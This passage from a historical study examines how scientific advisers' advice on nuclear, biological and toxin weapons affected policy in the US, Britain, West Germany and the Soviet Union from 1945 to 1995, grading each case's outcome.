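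The 1951 design also showed that a technical objection to a weapon loses its force once the weapon looks feasible. Oppenheimer's doubts had been partly practical, and he dropped his opposition when the bomb seemed likely to work. Milestone Documents attributes the reversal largely to his belief that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. He made his last attempt in 1952, when he chaired a State Department panel that urged the government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test in the hope of an agreement with Moscow. The test went ahead that autumn.

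### The security hearing of 1954

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The letter of charges came from Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past Communist associations, but the letter also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and discouraging others from working on it.

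A three-man board heard the case in secret in Washington the following spring. The transcript, the Atomic Energy Commission's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), records lawyers reading out passages from the advice of 1949 and Oppenheimer explaining that the annex he had signed was less "ethical and fundamental" than the one by Fermi and Rabi. He had to defend confidential advice he had given as an official adviser because it was being used as evidence about his reliability. The board accepted that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission confirmed the decision by four to one, though its majority relied on his character and associations and said it was not punishing his opinions. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision, citing a flawed process.

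The case gave later advisers a reason to be careful, since anyone who resisted a popular weapon now knew that a security board might one day read their file. Less famous scientists had already learned that dissent could put their clearance at risk. According to the museum's account, few of those who signed Szilard's petition went on working on weapons, because many could not get clearance and others did not want to.

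But some of Oppenheimer's allies still advised the government after the hearing. Rabi succeeded him as chairman of the General Advisory Committee and wrote to the commissioners about the case in June 1954. Rabi and Hans Bethe, another physicist who had testified for him, joined the President's Science Advisory Committee when it began in 1957. Some scientists probably softened their advice or declined to serve, but they left little evidence of it, so we cannot tell how the hearing affected candour.

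### JASON and Vietnam, 1966 to 1967

JASON began in 1960, when a group of mostly young academic physicists agreed to spend part of each summer on secret problems for the Pentagon. They kept their university jobs and chose their own new members. This gave them more independence than most Pentagon advisers, since officials could not pick members who agreed with them.

The barrier study of 1966 involved several dozen scientists from JASON and from universities around Boston. They argued against the bombing, saying it had had no measurable direct effect on the flow of men and supplies to the South. The barrier would consist of small mines and sensors, dropped from the air, to detect people and trucks and call in aircraft to attack them. Defense Secretary McNamara adopted the idea within weeks and set up a special organisation to build it.

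The government had no obligation to replace the bombing with the barrier. American aircraft flew about 79,000 attack sorties against the North in 1966 and about 108,000 in 1967. Late in 1967 a second JASON study again found that the bombing was not stopping the traffic. President Johnson did not substantially restrict the bombing until March 1968, after the Tet offensive had turned much of the public against the war. By then the sensors, which were meant to make bombing less necessary, were going into Laos, where they made some of it more precise by helping aircraft find trucks.

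The grade remains "no effect" because there is no evidence that the JASON study changed Johnson's mind. The study may have helped McNamara resist the generals, who wanted still heavier bombing, but he already had doubts about the bombing, and Johnson already wanted to limit it because he feared a war with China. The scientists might have done better to make the barrier conditional on a reduction in bombing, although summer consultants probably could not have enforced such a bargain.

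Dyson, Weinberg and their colleagues Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright finished JASON's study of tactical nuclear weapons in March 1967. They left out moral arguments and reasoned as military analysts. Troops scattered in a forest make poor targets for nuclear weapons, but American forces depended on a few large ports and air bases, which would be excellent targets if the Soviet Union or China gave such weapons to the other side.

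Officials could check this reasoning for themselves, so if the theory of verifiable evidence is right, it should have had a good chance of persuading them. But McNamara already opposed using nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that he needed persuading. The reasoning also does not seem to have settled the matter for the military. In early 1968, with American marines under siege at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland's command began secret contingency planning, code-named Fracture Jaw, to have nuclear weapons available in South Vietnam. Johnson feared a wider war and stopped the planning when he found out. No known document links his order to the JASON report. The report may have strengthened existing reluctance in the Pentagon, but its effect still cannot be determined.

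### The President's Science Advisory Committee, 1967 to 1973

President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It grew out of an earlier, less powerful committee. The members, most of them academic scientists, served part-time, and the chairman was usually the president's own science adviser. They could study a weapon without having to please the service that wanted it. Some of their advice contributed to the test ban and the renunciation of biological weapons, but the presidents they served were harder to persuade on missile defence.

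In January 1967 the Joint Chiefs wanted a large system to protect American cities against Soviet missiles. Johnson called in the current and former presidential science advisers and the Pentagon's current and former research directors. He asked whether it would work and whether he should deploy it, and they all said no. That September McNamara announced a light system called Sentinel, ostensibly directed against China, in a speech that mostly explained why a heavy one would be futile. The Joint Chiefs got less than they wanted, but McNamara had opposed the heavy system for years because Moscow could defeat it cheaply by adding warheads, and Johnson wanted to deny the Republicans an election issue. Because the scientists said what McNamara was already saying, we can't tell what effect their private advice had.

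They had more success in public. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could confuse the system with decoys. When the Army began choosing sites near Chicago, Seattle and Boston, local scientists helped residents to organise against them. Many people with no opinion on decoys objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. President Nixon suspended the programme, and in March 1969 replaced it with Safeguard, which would defend missile silos in thinly populated areas.

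At open Senate hearings that spring, Bethe and several former presidential advisers testified against Safeguard, arguing that its radars were few and vulnerable and that the system had not been designed for its new role. The administration tried to show that independent scientists also supported the system. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard told senators that he had consulted Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist and former member of the President's Science Advisory Committee. Panofsky then testified that they had met by chance at an airport and that he opposed the system, a correction that a confidential adviser could not have made so quickly.

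In August 1969 the Senate rejected an amendment to stop Safeguard, with senators split 50–50 and Vice President Spiro Agnew voting against it. Nixon got his system, but the narrow margin allowed Congress to demand limits, and in 1970 it refused to fund sites beyond the missile fields. The United States completed one site, in North Dakota, and Congress voted to close it in 1975, the year it became fully operational. The public campaign's grade is "narrowed or delayed". The scientists share the credit with angry residents and senators worried about cost, and the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union, which limited each side to two sites, probably did more than any of them to keep the system small.

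Garwin took a greater risk when he publicly opposed the supersonic transport, a government-funded airliner. Although the aircraft was civil, the dispute is the clearest test of what an adviser gained by going public. In 1969 Garwin chaired a White House panel that advised the government to withdraw its support. Nixon decided that September to continue the project and kept the report confidential. In 1970, while still a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, Garwin testified to Congress against the aircraft, drawing on public information and not disclosing the panel's report. One of his most effective points was that the aircraft would make as much noise on take-off as 50 jumbo jets.

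Congress ended the funding in March 1971, with a Senate vote of 51 to 46. The government did not release Garwin's report until that August, after a lawsuit, so the written advice cannot have swayed the vote. His testimony may have, but environmental groups had also run a large campaign, and many members disliked the cost. The confidential report had no effect on Nixon. The public testimony was partly responsible for the change in the government's plan, because it gave sceptical members a technical case from someone the White House itself had chosen to study the question.

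After winning re-election, Nixon accepted the committee members' customary resignations and appointed no replacements. In January 1973 he announced that he would abolish the White House science office as well. The administration described this as a reduction in White House staff, which it was also making elsewhere. Many scientists attributed the decisions to the testimony on missile defence and the airliner, which Nixon's aides had resented. Both explanations could be true, since a president who is cutting staff has reason to start with people who have caused him trouble.

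Garwin and the missile defence witnesses had bypassed the president by testifying to Congress, which controlled the money and could hear them in public. But if their testimony helped to end the committee, it also helped to deprive later scientists of a private route to the president. Congress re-established a White House science office by law in 1976 but did not bring back the old committee.

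## Archival cases: advice followed by a change of policy, 1958 to 1995

Presidents have also done what scientific advisers recommended. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, gave up biological weapons in 1969 and toxins in 1970, and decided in 1995 to seek a ban on even the smallest nuclear explosions. But each time other people, including protesters, foreign governments and, in 1969, the secretary of defence, wanted the same result for their own reasons.

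### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1958 to 1963

In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries began calling for an end to testing. In 1957 President Eisenhower's government would stop testing only as part of a wider disarmament agreement that also ended the production of nuclear material for weapons. Most of his technical advice came from opponents of a ban, including Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. That summer Teller and Lawrence told him that more tests would produce "clean" bombs with almost no fallout.

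The President's Science Advisory Committee, then new, gave Eisenhower a second opinion on nuclear testing. Early in 1958 a government panel under Hans Bethe reported that a network of monitoring stations could detect all but small underground tests. In April the committee concluded that a test ban would favour the United States, which was ahead in warhead design, and its chairman, James Killian, told the president. Eisenhower replied that the scientists who wanted more tests had never fully convinced him.

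That month Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study how to police a ban on nuclear tests. The Geneva Conference of Experts, with scientists from four Western and four Communist countries, met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which they thought could detect underground explosions as small as five kilotons, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that the stations could not identify. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year while the talks went on. The suspension began that autumn and lasted almost three years.

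The change of policy was real and followed the committee's advice. But the Soviet Union had announced its own suspension on 31 March, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to respond because he thought the United States was losing world opinion. Eisenhower had resisted similar political pressure in 1957, when the scientists he heard from told him a ban would be dangerous. The new advice therefore probably mattered, though it might not have been enough without Dulles.

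New findings soon undermined the technical agreement. American underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than the Geneva experts had assumed, so their network could reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Bethe, who favoured a ban, had to explain this to the Soviet delegation. Opponents of a ban used these findings to demand more inspections than Moscow would allow. Better seismology later let Washington reduce its demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three.

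Tests in the atmosphere were much easier to detect, because aircraft could collect their radioactive debris far from Soviet territory. In April 1959, Eisenhower offered to ban only atmospheric tests, and President Kennedy made similar offers in September 1961 and August 1962. Khrushchev refused each time but changed his mind in July 1963, and negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. Florick (1996), in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments*, classes it as a treaty that protected the environment rather than one that limited nuclear forces.

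Advice to American presidents cannot explain the timing of the treaty, since the Americans had been offering much the same one for four years. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better explanation, because it frightened both leaders into looking for an agreement. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China and had reason to improve relations with the West.

Fallout protests help explain why Washington kept making the offer. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers collected children's milk teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave much of the credit for the treaty to protest groups such as Women Strike for Peace and to the chemist Linus Pauling, who had gathered thousands of scientists' signatures against testing. Wiesner had good reason to credit the government's own advisers instead, so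 his testimony deserves some weight.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only after Kennedy promised vigorous underground testing, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The grade is "narrowed or delayed". The scientists helped bring about the 1958 suspension of tests and established that a ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors, but the protests and the Cuban missile crisis probably did more to produce the treaty. The science committee had wanted a complete ban, and disagreement among scientists helped prevent one.

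### Biological weapons, 1969

The United States had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years when President Nixon took office. The programme had "finally reached fruition", according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, and its stockpile included 220 pounds of anthrax. But National Security Council staff reviewed the subject in 1969 and found no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological weapons.

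Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was one of the programme's main critics. In 1963 he worked as a summer consultant to the government's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, with a top secret clearance. He visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, where a colonel told him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson recalled in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, that he saw this as the best argument against developing it. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most other countries could not, so it had no reason to introduce a cheap substitute.

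Meselson testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session on 30 April 1969. According to *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he called biological weapons "useless and foolish" as a strategic threat between nuclear powers in the published version of his testimony. Germs take days to cause illness and do not damage missiles, so the victim could still retaliate. Senator Stuart Symington objected that the victim might not know who had attacked. Meselson agreed, but thought it would be lunacy for an attacker to count on going unidentified with America's nuclear forces intact.

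On the same day, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Laird explained that he expected growing criticism of the programmes. His memo is among the declassified documents in Wampler's (2001) collection *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 a nerve agent had apparently escaped from a test in Utah and killed about 6,000 sheep. Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May.

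Meselson knew Kissinger well. They had eaten lunch in the same building at Harvard, and when they met by chance at Boston's airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meanwhile the President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own study and recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stockpile. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations in a memo to Kissinger on 22 October.

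Laird pursued the same goal from inside the Pentagon. Summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that he asked to be consulted as his department drafted its papers. He reminded a subordinate in a handwritten note that he had requested the study himself and hoped to see his instructions followed. By November he wanted to limit biological work to defence and protection against technological surprise, and State Department officials advised their secretary to support him. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive capability.

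Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would renounce all biological warfare, confine its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. The first item in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) replaced the term "chemical and biological warfare" with two separate categories. Laird had proposed this at a staff meeting that summer, which suggests that he influenced even the wording.

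The weapons' low military value is a strong rival explanation. The programme's technical success does not rule it out, since even a working weapon can add little to an arsenal that already has nuclear and chemical weapons. The Vietnam controversy is another rival explanation. Nixon gave up germ weapons, which American forces were not using, but kept the tear gas and herbicides they were using in Vietnam. The foreword to Meselson, Bunn and colleagues (1970), *Symposium on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, reports that the UN General Assembly soon voted 80 to 3, with the United States among the three, that international law forbade those too. Nixon evidently wanted to be seen as a peacemaker, and the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this.

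The scientists' effect has to be graded "cannot be told". They made their recommendation before the decision and got almost everything they asked for, but so did Laird, who had more power and had started the review. The scientists may also have influenced Laird, though he gave public criticism as his reason.

Nixon also used the scientists' prestige to support the decision. His statement thanked the scientific community for contributing to the review through the President's Science Advisory Committee. Two months earlier, however, he had kept a White House panel's report against the supersonic airliner confidential. Boswell treats such selective publicity as a sign that officials are using research to support a position they already hold.

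### Toxins, 1970

Nixon's announcement did not settle what to do about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that cannot themselves reproduce. The Pentagon had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, which is lethal, and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin that incapacitates people. The Joint Chiefs thought only the second was worth further research. Kissinger ordered a separate review on 31 December 1969, and it produced three options:

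| Option | Policy | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| I | Keep the right to develop and stockpile all toxins | Joint Chiefs |
| II | Give up toxins made by biological processes, but allow those made by chemical synthesis | Laird, DuBridge and, by Meselson's account, Kissinger |
| III | Give up all toxin weapons and limit research to defence | Arms control agency and State Department |

The president's science adviser did not recommend the strictest limit on toxin weapons. In *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, DuBridge (1970) argued that Option II would answer most of the critics while letting the Pentagon develop synthetic toxins. Smith recommended the stricter Option III in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, arguing that the case for toxin weapons was weak and that they would do serious political harm at home and abroad.

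That January, Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson 1970). In it he asked which policy would serve the government's goals, rather than whether toxins were really chemicals or biological agents. He began with military value. Nerve agents can penetrate the skin, so they force enemy troops into cumbersome suits that slow them down. Toxins have to be inhaled and a mask stops them, so they would kill unprotected civilians without hampering soldiers much. He conceded that future toxins might be far more poisonous than nerve agents, but thought this would save only some shipping weight.

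He also argued that it made no sense for the United States to pioneer toxin weapons, because they might give poorer countries a cheap way to attack large areas. The United States could afford to use thousands of tons of conventional munitions a day in Vietnam, but few other countries could. He added that a toxin programme would require secret work at Fort Detrick and the weapons plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, which would make the renunciation of germ weapons less convincing.

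The last part of the argument concerned Nixon's credibility. Meselson quoted a *Washington Post* editorial, which said the president could hardly have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

In February, at his retreat in Key Biscayne, Florida, Nixon chose Option III. According to Meselson, Kissinger telephoned that evening to find a copy of the paper, trying Meselson first and then a mutual friend. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on credibility was the only part that had mattered to the president. Meselson would normally have left such a section out, because he saw himself as a scientific and military adviser, not a politician.

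This is more direct evidence than historians have for the decision of 1969. The paper is dated, and Kissinger's copy has his assistant's markings. The president also chose a stricter policy than his defence secretary, his science adviser and apparently Kissinger had recommended. But the only source for the crucial conversation is Meselson's recollection, more than 50 years later, of what Kissinger told him. Meselson also misremembered the editorial, replacing typhoid with nerve gas. Smith had made much the same political argument. Under Option III, the United States would also give up little, because it did not yet know how to make toxins by chemical synthesis.

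The grade is "changed", though with less confidence than the story might seem to justify. Meselson probably helped turn a partial limit into a complete one. The theory that technical objections work better than moral ones needs some adjustment here, because Nixon was apparently persuaded by the prospect of looking like a hypocrite rather than by either kind of objection.

In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept shellfish toxin, anthrax and other agents in apparent violation of Nixon's orders.

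### The zero-yield test ban, 1995

Congress had limited the options on nuclear testing before the scientists' most important report. A law of October 1992 suspended American tests for nine months, allowed at most 15 more and required a complete halt by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped. President George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly. The tests it allowed had to serve specific purposes. For example, a safety test had to be part of adding a particular safety feature to an existing warhead, and the president had to certify that a reliability test was vital to national security.

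In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary to approve all 15 tests. She held a meeting to hear the arguments. Von Hippel (2019), one of the outside experts present, describes it in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*. He and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons physicist, questioned whether the tests met the law's conditions. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, and the Navy had already rejected it. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and long-standing government adviser, thought the tests were politically necessary because a treaty would need the laboratory directors' support to pass the Senate.

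O'Leary decided against testing. Von Hippel recalls one laboratory director saying, in effect, that the laboratories could agree if they got as much money for not testing as for testing. Their new programme, stockpile stewardship, would maintain the warheads with computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments, and the White House soon set a minimum weapons budget of $3.6 billion a year. Von Hippel reports second-hand that the secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed O'Leary, but that President Clinton sided with her. Clinton extended the suspension in July 1993.

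That left the question of what a "comprehensive" ban would prohibit. By 1995 the Pentagon wanted to allow explosions of up to 500 tons, and American policy favoured at least some tiny "hydronuclear" tests. The Energy Department asked JASON to determine how much such tests would help to maintain existing weapons. Drell chaired the 14-person study group, which included Richard Garwin and four people with long careers in the weapons laboratories. Their experience made it hard to dismiss the study as the work of outsiders.

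The technical question turned on how a modern warhead works. A small fission bomb, the primary, sets off a larger thermonuclear stage, the secondary. To increase the primary's power, designers add a gas of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which begins to fuse and releases neutrons that speed up the fission. This is called boosting. A test too small to start it reveals little about whether the weapon will work. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, assessed what each size of test could add:

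| Yield, in TNT equivalent | What a test could examine | JASON's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether an accident that set off the explosive at one point would cause a nuclear explosion | No present or expected need; the test requires drastic changes to the weapon |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before boosting | A partial and possibly misleading guide to performance |
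| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn | Some value, but only if testing continues indefinitely |
| Over about 10,000 tons | Whether a repaired primary reaches full power and ignites the secondary | Possibly necessary after a serious, unexpected failure |

The 500-ton test was the hardest case. If the laboratories remanufactured an ageing primary, a test of this size could add some confidence that it still worked. But they would have to run the tests after remanufacturing the weapons, perhaps decades later, so a few final tests before the treaty would not help much. Allowing such tests permanently would turn a comprehensive ban into a limit on the size of tests.

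In *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*, Garwin (1995) described another problem with small tests. They could miss defects if the first stage of boosting was less sensitive to them than the full explosion. If it was more sensitive, a good weapon might fail the test, and the laboratories might redesign it and then need full-scale tests of the new design.

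Drell and colleagues concluded that the United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons and could sign a permanent test ban if it funded stewardship and could withdraw should a grave problem arise. Drell briefed senior officials and the heads of the laboratories in the weeks before the report's release on 4 August. On 11 August Clinton announced that he would seek a "true zero yield" treaty. Cornwell (1995) reported in *US backs end to nuclear testing* that Clinton had overruled the Pentagon on 500-ton tests and dropped American support for hydronuclear tests, and that an experts' report seemed to have decided the debate.

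In his statement, published with his *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (1995), Clinton cited assurances from the energy secretary and the directors of the weapons laboratories that stewardship could maintain the deterrent. He did not mention JASON. He also promised annual certification of the stockpile, readiness to resume testing and better monitoring. Kennedy had made similar promises to the Joint Chiefs in 1963.

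There were also diplomatic reasons for a ban without exceptions. In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed to complete a test ban by 1996, and France adopted language similar to Clinton's the day before his announcement. It would have been harder to persuade other states to accept a ban that made exceptions for the nuclear powers.

The report's meaning was in dispute before Clinton spoke. On 4 August a senator read part of it aloud to support $50 million for hydronuclear tests, and the Energy Department released the full text the same day. In the Congressional Record (1995) for 5 September, a senator calls it a political report whose conclusions were "generally preordained". He said that some members of the study supported hydronuclear tests and that its vague consensus let both sides claim it. He was right that the report endorsed experiments with explosives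 and nuclear material, but it endorsed only those that never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. It also said, clearly enough, that nobody had made a persuasive case for using hydronuclear tests to detect small changes in a weapon's performance.

The decision is graded "changed" because Clinton dropped a policy that would have allowed small explosions, after technical advisers told him he could do so safely. JASON's own influence is harder to establish, because the assurance Clinton cited came from the laboratory directors, who had a large budget at stake. But JASON had just briefed the directors, and its report answered the Pentagon's main technical argument. Without either assurance, Clinton would have found it much harder to overrule the Pentagon, even though he already wanted a treaty. The Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, but the United States had not resumed testing when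 von Hippel wrote 20 years later.

### What the overruled advisers lacked

Each decision left the government with an alternative it considered good enough. It could still test underground after the test ban, retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons after renouncing biological and toxin weapons, and maintain its warheads with simulations after the zero-yield decision. Each president was also at least open to the change. Eisenhower doubted the advocates of testing, Nixon had no personal stake in the germ weapons he had inherited, and Clinton had already opposed further tests in 1993.

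Some of the overruled scientists had also offered substitutes, such as atomic bombs instead of the hydrogen bomb and the barrier instead of bombing North Vietnam, but Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb anyway and Johnson kept bombing. Powerful allies were not enough either, since McNamara agreed with JASON and most of the atomic energy commissioners opposed the hydrogen bomb. Those scientists lacked a president who thought he could accept the consequences of giving up the weapon or the bombing. The Chicago scientists of 1945 were in an even weaker position, because they were asking for delay in a war that the bomb might end.

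These cases count as successes partly because of their outcomes, so comparing them can't prove that a willing president is essential. The comparison does suggest that advisers are better at extending a limit than at starting one. By 1970 Nixon had publicly renounced biological weapons, and by 1995 Clinton had publicly committed himself to a test ban. Advisers could then argue that an exception would add little military value and would undermine the president's promise. A public commitment to restraint can therefore help experts, although Thomson's account of Vietnam suggested that public commitments make leaders stop listening to them.

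## Comparisons with Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union

American scientists whom the president ignored could still turn to Congress. Physicists in Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union had similar training and worried about the same weapons in the same years, but their governments made decisions very differently. If their advice had different effects, the political system is one likely reason, along with differences in wealth and in how much each country depended on an ally.

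The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that experts' influence depends on how centralised the state is. In a centralised state a handful of people make the decisions, so experts have few ways to reach them, but once they persuade the leader, the bureaucracy carries out their advice. In a decentralised state, as Price (2003) summarises the argument in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, experts have many ways to introduce new ideas, but those ideas are hard to put into effect. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, drew mainly on Soviet policy in the 1980s. He chose it as a hard case because earlier scholars had expected a secretive, authoritarian government to be among the least open to outside ideas, especially on security.

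### Britain

In August 1945 the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, set up an Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy. One member was Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had directed the navy's operational research during the war. When an MP asked that October whether scientists' views on sharing atomic information would get due weight, Attlee replied that he had shown his wish to do this by appointing the committee (Hansard, 1945).

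A few weeks later Blackett wrote a paper against a British bomb. He thought making one would reduce the country's security in the long run. No other committee member supported him, the chiefs of staff rejected the argument, and Attlee dismissed him as a layman in political and military matters.

Blackett still had access to Attlee. In November 1946 he sent him a promised note on what Britain should do if the United Nations talks on atomic energy broke down (*Blackett's copy of letter to Clement Attlee, Prime Minister*, 1946). On 8 January 1947, at the only meeting of a special committee, six ministers approved work on a bomb. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) points out that the ministers responsible for spending were absent, although the government could not afford the project. Blackett's own committee had no part in the decision. His papers from that committee,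 listed in Alton, Weiskittel and Latham-Jackson's *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Patrick Maynard Stuart Blackett* (1979), run to April 1949, so officials seem to have found it easier to bypass him than to remove him.

The grade is "no effect". Attlee's ministers had leaned towards a bomb from the start, and the American decision in August 1946 to stop sharing nuclear information, even with allies, strengthened their case. Blackett could not easily appeal to Parliament because the government hid the programme's cost from it. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was amazed to find that his predecessors had concealed about £100 million, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. Blackett published his objections as a book in 1948. The publisher's summary of Nye's *Blackett* (2004) says that critics called him an apologist for Stalin and that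 the FBI watched him.

Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist by training, had much better access. He was chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence from 1960 to 1966 and to the whole government from 1964 to 1971. He ran war games to test what would happen if armies in Europe used tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use against troops. He said in Digital Commonwealth's *Interview with Solly Zuckerman, 1987* (1987) that the result would have been "chaos of a fantastic kind" and rapid escalation. In 1962 and 1963 he drafted a set of propositions about these weapons and sent them round for comment. The file, the University of East Anglia's *Tactical nuclear weapons. SZ's Twenty Propositions*, includes replies from civil servants and service chiefs.

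NATO went on planning to use such weapons, even though Zuckerman made a technical argument from a trusted position and officials could check it by running the games themselves. In 1982 he was still telling reporters that the plan was an illusion. His effect on the doctrine is also graded "no effect", though he may have made British ministers more doubtful in private. Even if he had persuaded them, Britain could not have rewritten the alliance's plans alone.

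Neither man resigned in protest, so their careers do not test Thomson's idea that resignation is a stronger threat in a parliamentary system.

### West Germany

In 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government wanted tactical nuclear weapons for its new army, and West German physicists refused to take part. Several physicists on the government's nuclear commission, including Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, first tried to talk the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, out of the plan. According to the University of Göttingen, they concluded that this had failed when Adenauer publicly described the weapons on 5 April as little more than a development of artillery.

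A week later, eighteen physicists corrected Adenauer in *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957). They explained that a tactical atomic bomb was as destructive as an ordinary atomic bomb, and said that none of them would help to make, test or use atomic weapons, though they would gladly go on working on peaceful nuclear energy. The signatories were not pacifists, and the Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) praised them for avoiding hysteria and for not extending their protest to nuclear warfare as a whole.

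Adenauer was furious and said the scientists did not know enough about foreign policy to judge. Then he invited five of them to Bonn, where the two sides agreed on a statement that the government would not produce its own nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to ask the physicists to work on any. This conceded nothing, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the deal that allowed it to rearm and join NATO. Adenauer's party won an outright majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, though the warheads stayed in American custody.

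The physicists had no effect on the plan they objected to. They were extremely hard to replace, which should have given them leverage according to Hirschman's theory, but the government did not need their labour because the United States would supply the weapons. Their refusal would have mattered only if West Germany had tried to build its own bomb. Strauss did explore a joint project with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958, until Charles de Gaulle ended it. Opposition from leading scientists may have made a purely German project less attractive, but alliance politics explains the outcome better. West Germany got access to American warheads under American control, and its allies would not have tolerated much more.

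In a dissertation on the eighteen signatories, Lorenz finds that they acted together but for different reasons, and discusses the declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physics. Their mixed motives do not make the facts they gave about tactical weapons any less correct.

### Sakharov and nuclear testing

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill 10,000 people, most of them far away and not yet born. In 1958 he proposed that the Soviet Union delay its next tests and redesign its new devices so that the military could adopt them without testing. He also wanted more computers and experiments that could stand in for full explosions. Khrushchev resumed tests that autumn anyway. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces this list from Sakharov's memoirs. His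 proposals anticipated by 35 years the stewardship programme that helped President Clinton give up testing.

In July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he would resume nuclear testing after a pause of almost three years. Sakharov was the only one to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He said the tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" and not a head of government if he listened to people like Sakharov. Attlee and Adenauer had also told their physicists, though less rudely, to leave politics to politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and on 30 October the Soviet Union tested a bomb developed under him, the most powerful ever exploded.

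The next year he tried to stop one of two large tests because he thought it was technically unnecessary. He failed again, and later called it the most terrible lesson of his life.

Sakharov thought he had done better with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In 1962 Viktor Adamskii, a colleague at the weapons laboratory, suggested banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, which would avoid the quarrel over inspections. Adamskii later described how he and his colleagues tried to interest policymakers in the idea. Sakharov recalled taking it to the minister in charge of nuclear weapons and hearing some months later that there was great interest at the top. The Atomic Heritage Foundation goes further and says that Sakharov's concern contributed to the Soviet decision to sign.

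The evidence is too weak to determine how much Sakharov affected the test ban treaty. The United States had been offering such a treaty since 1959, so Khrushchev did not need Sakharov to suggest it, and he accepted it only after the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet officials may have seen an American proposal as safer once their own bomb designer recommended it. But the main source for Sakharov's role is his own memoirs, which he wrote in internal exile and had to partly rewrite after the secret police stole his drafts.

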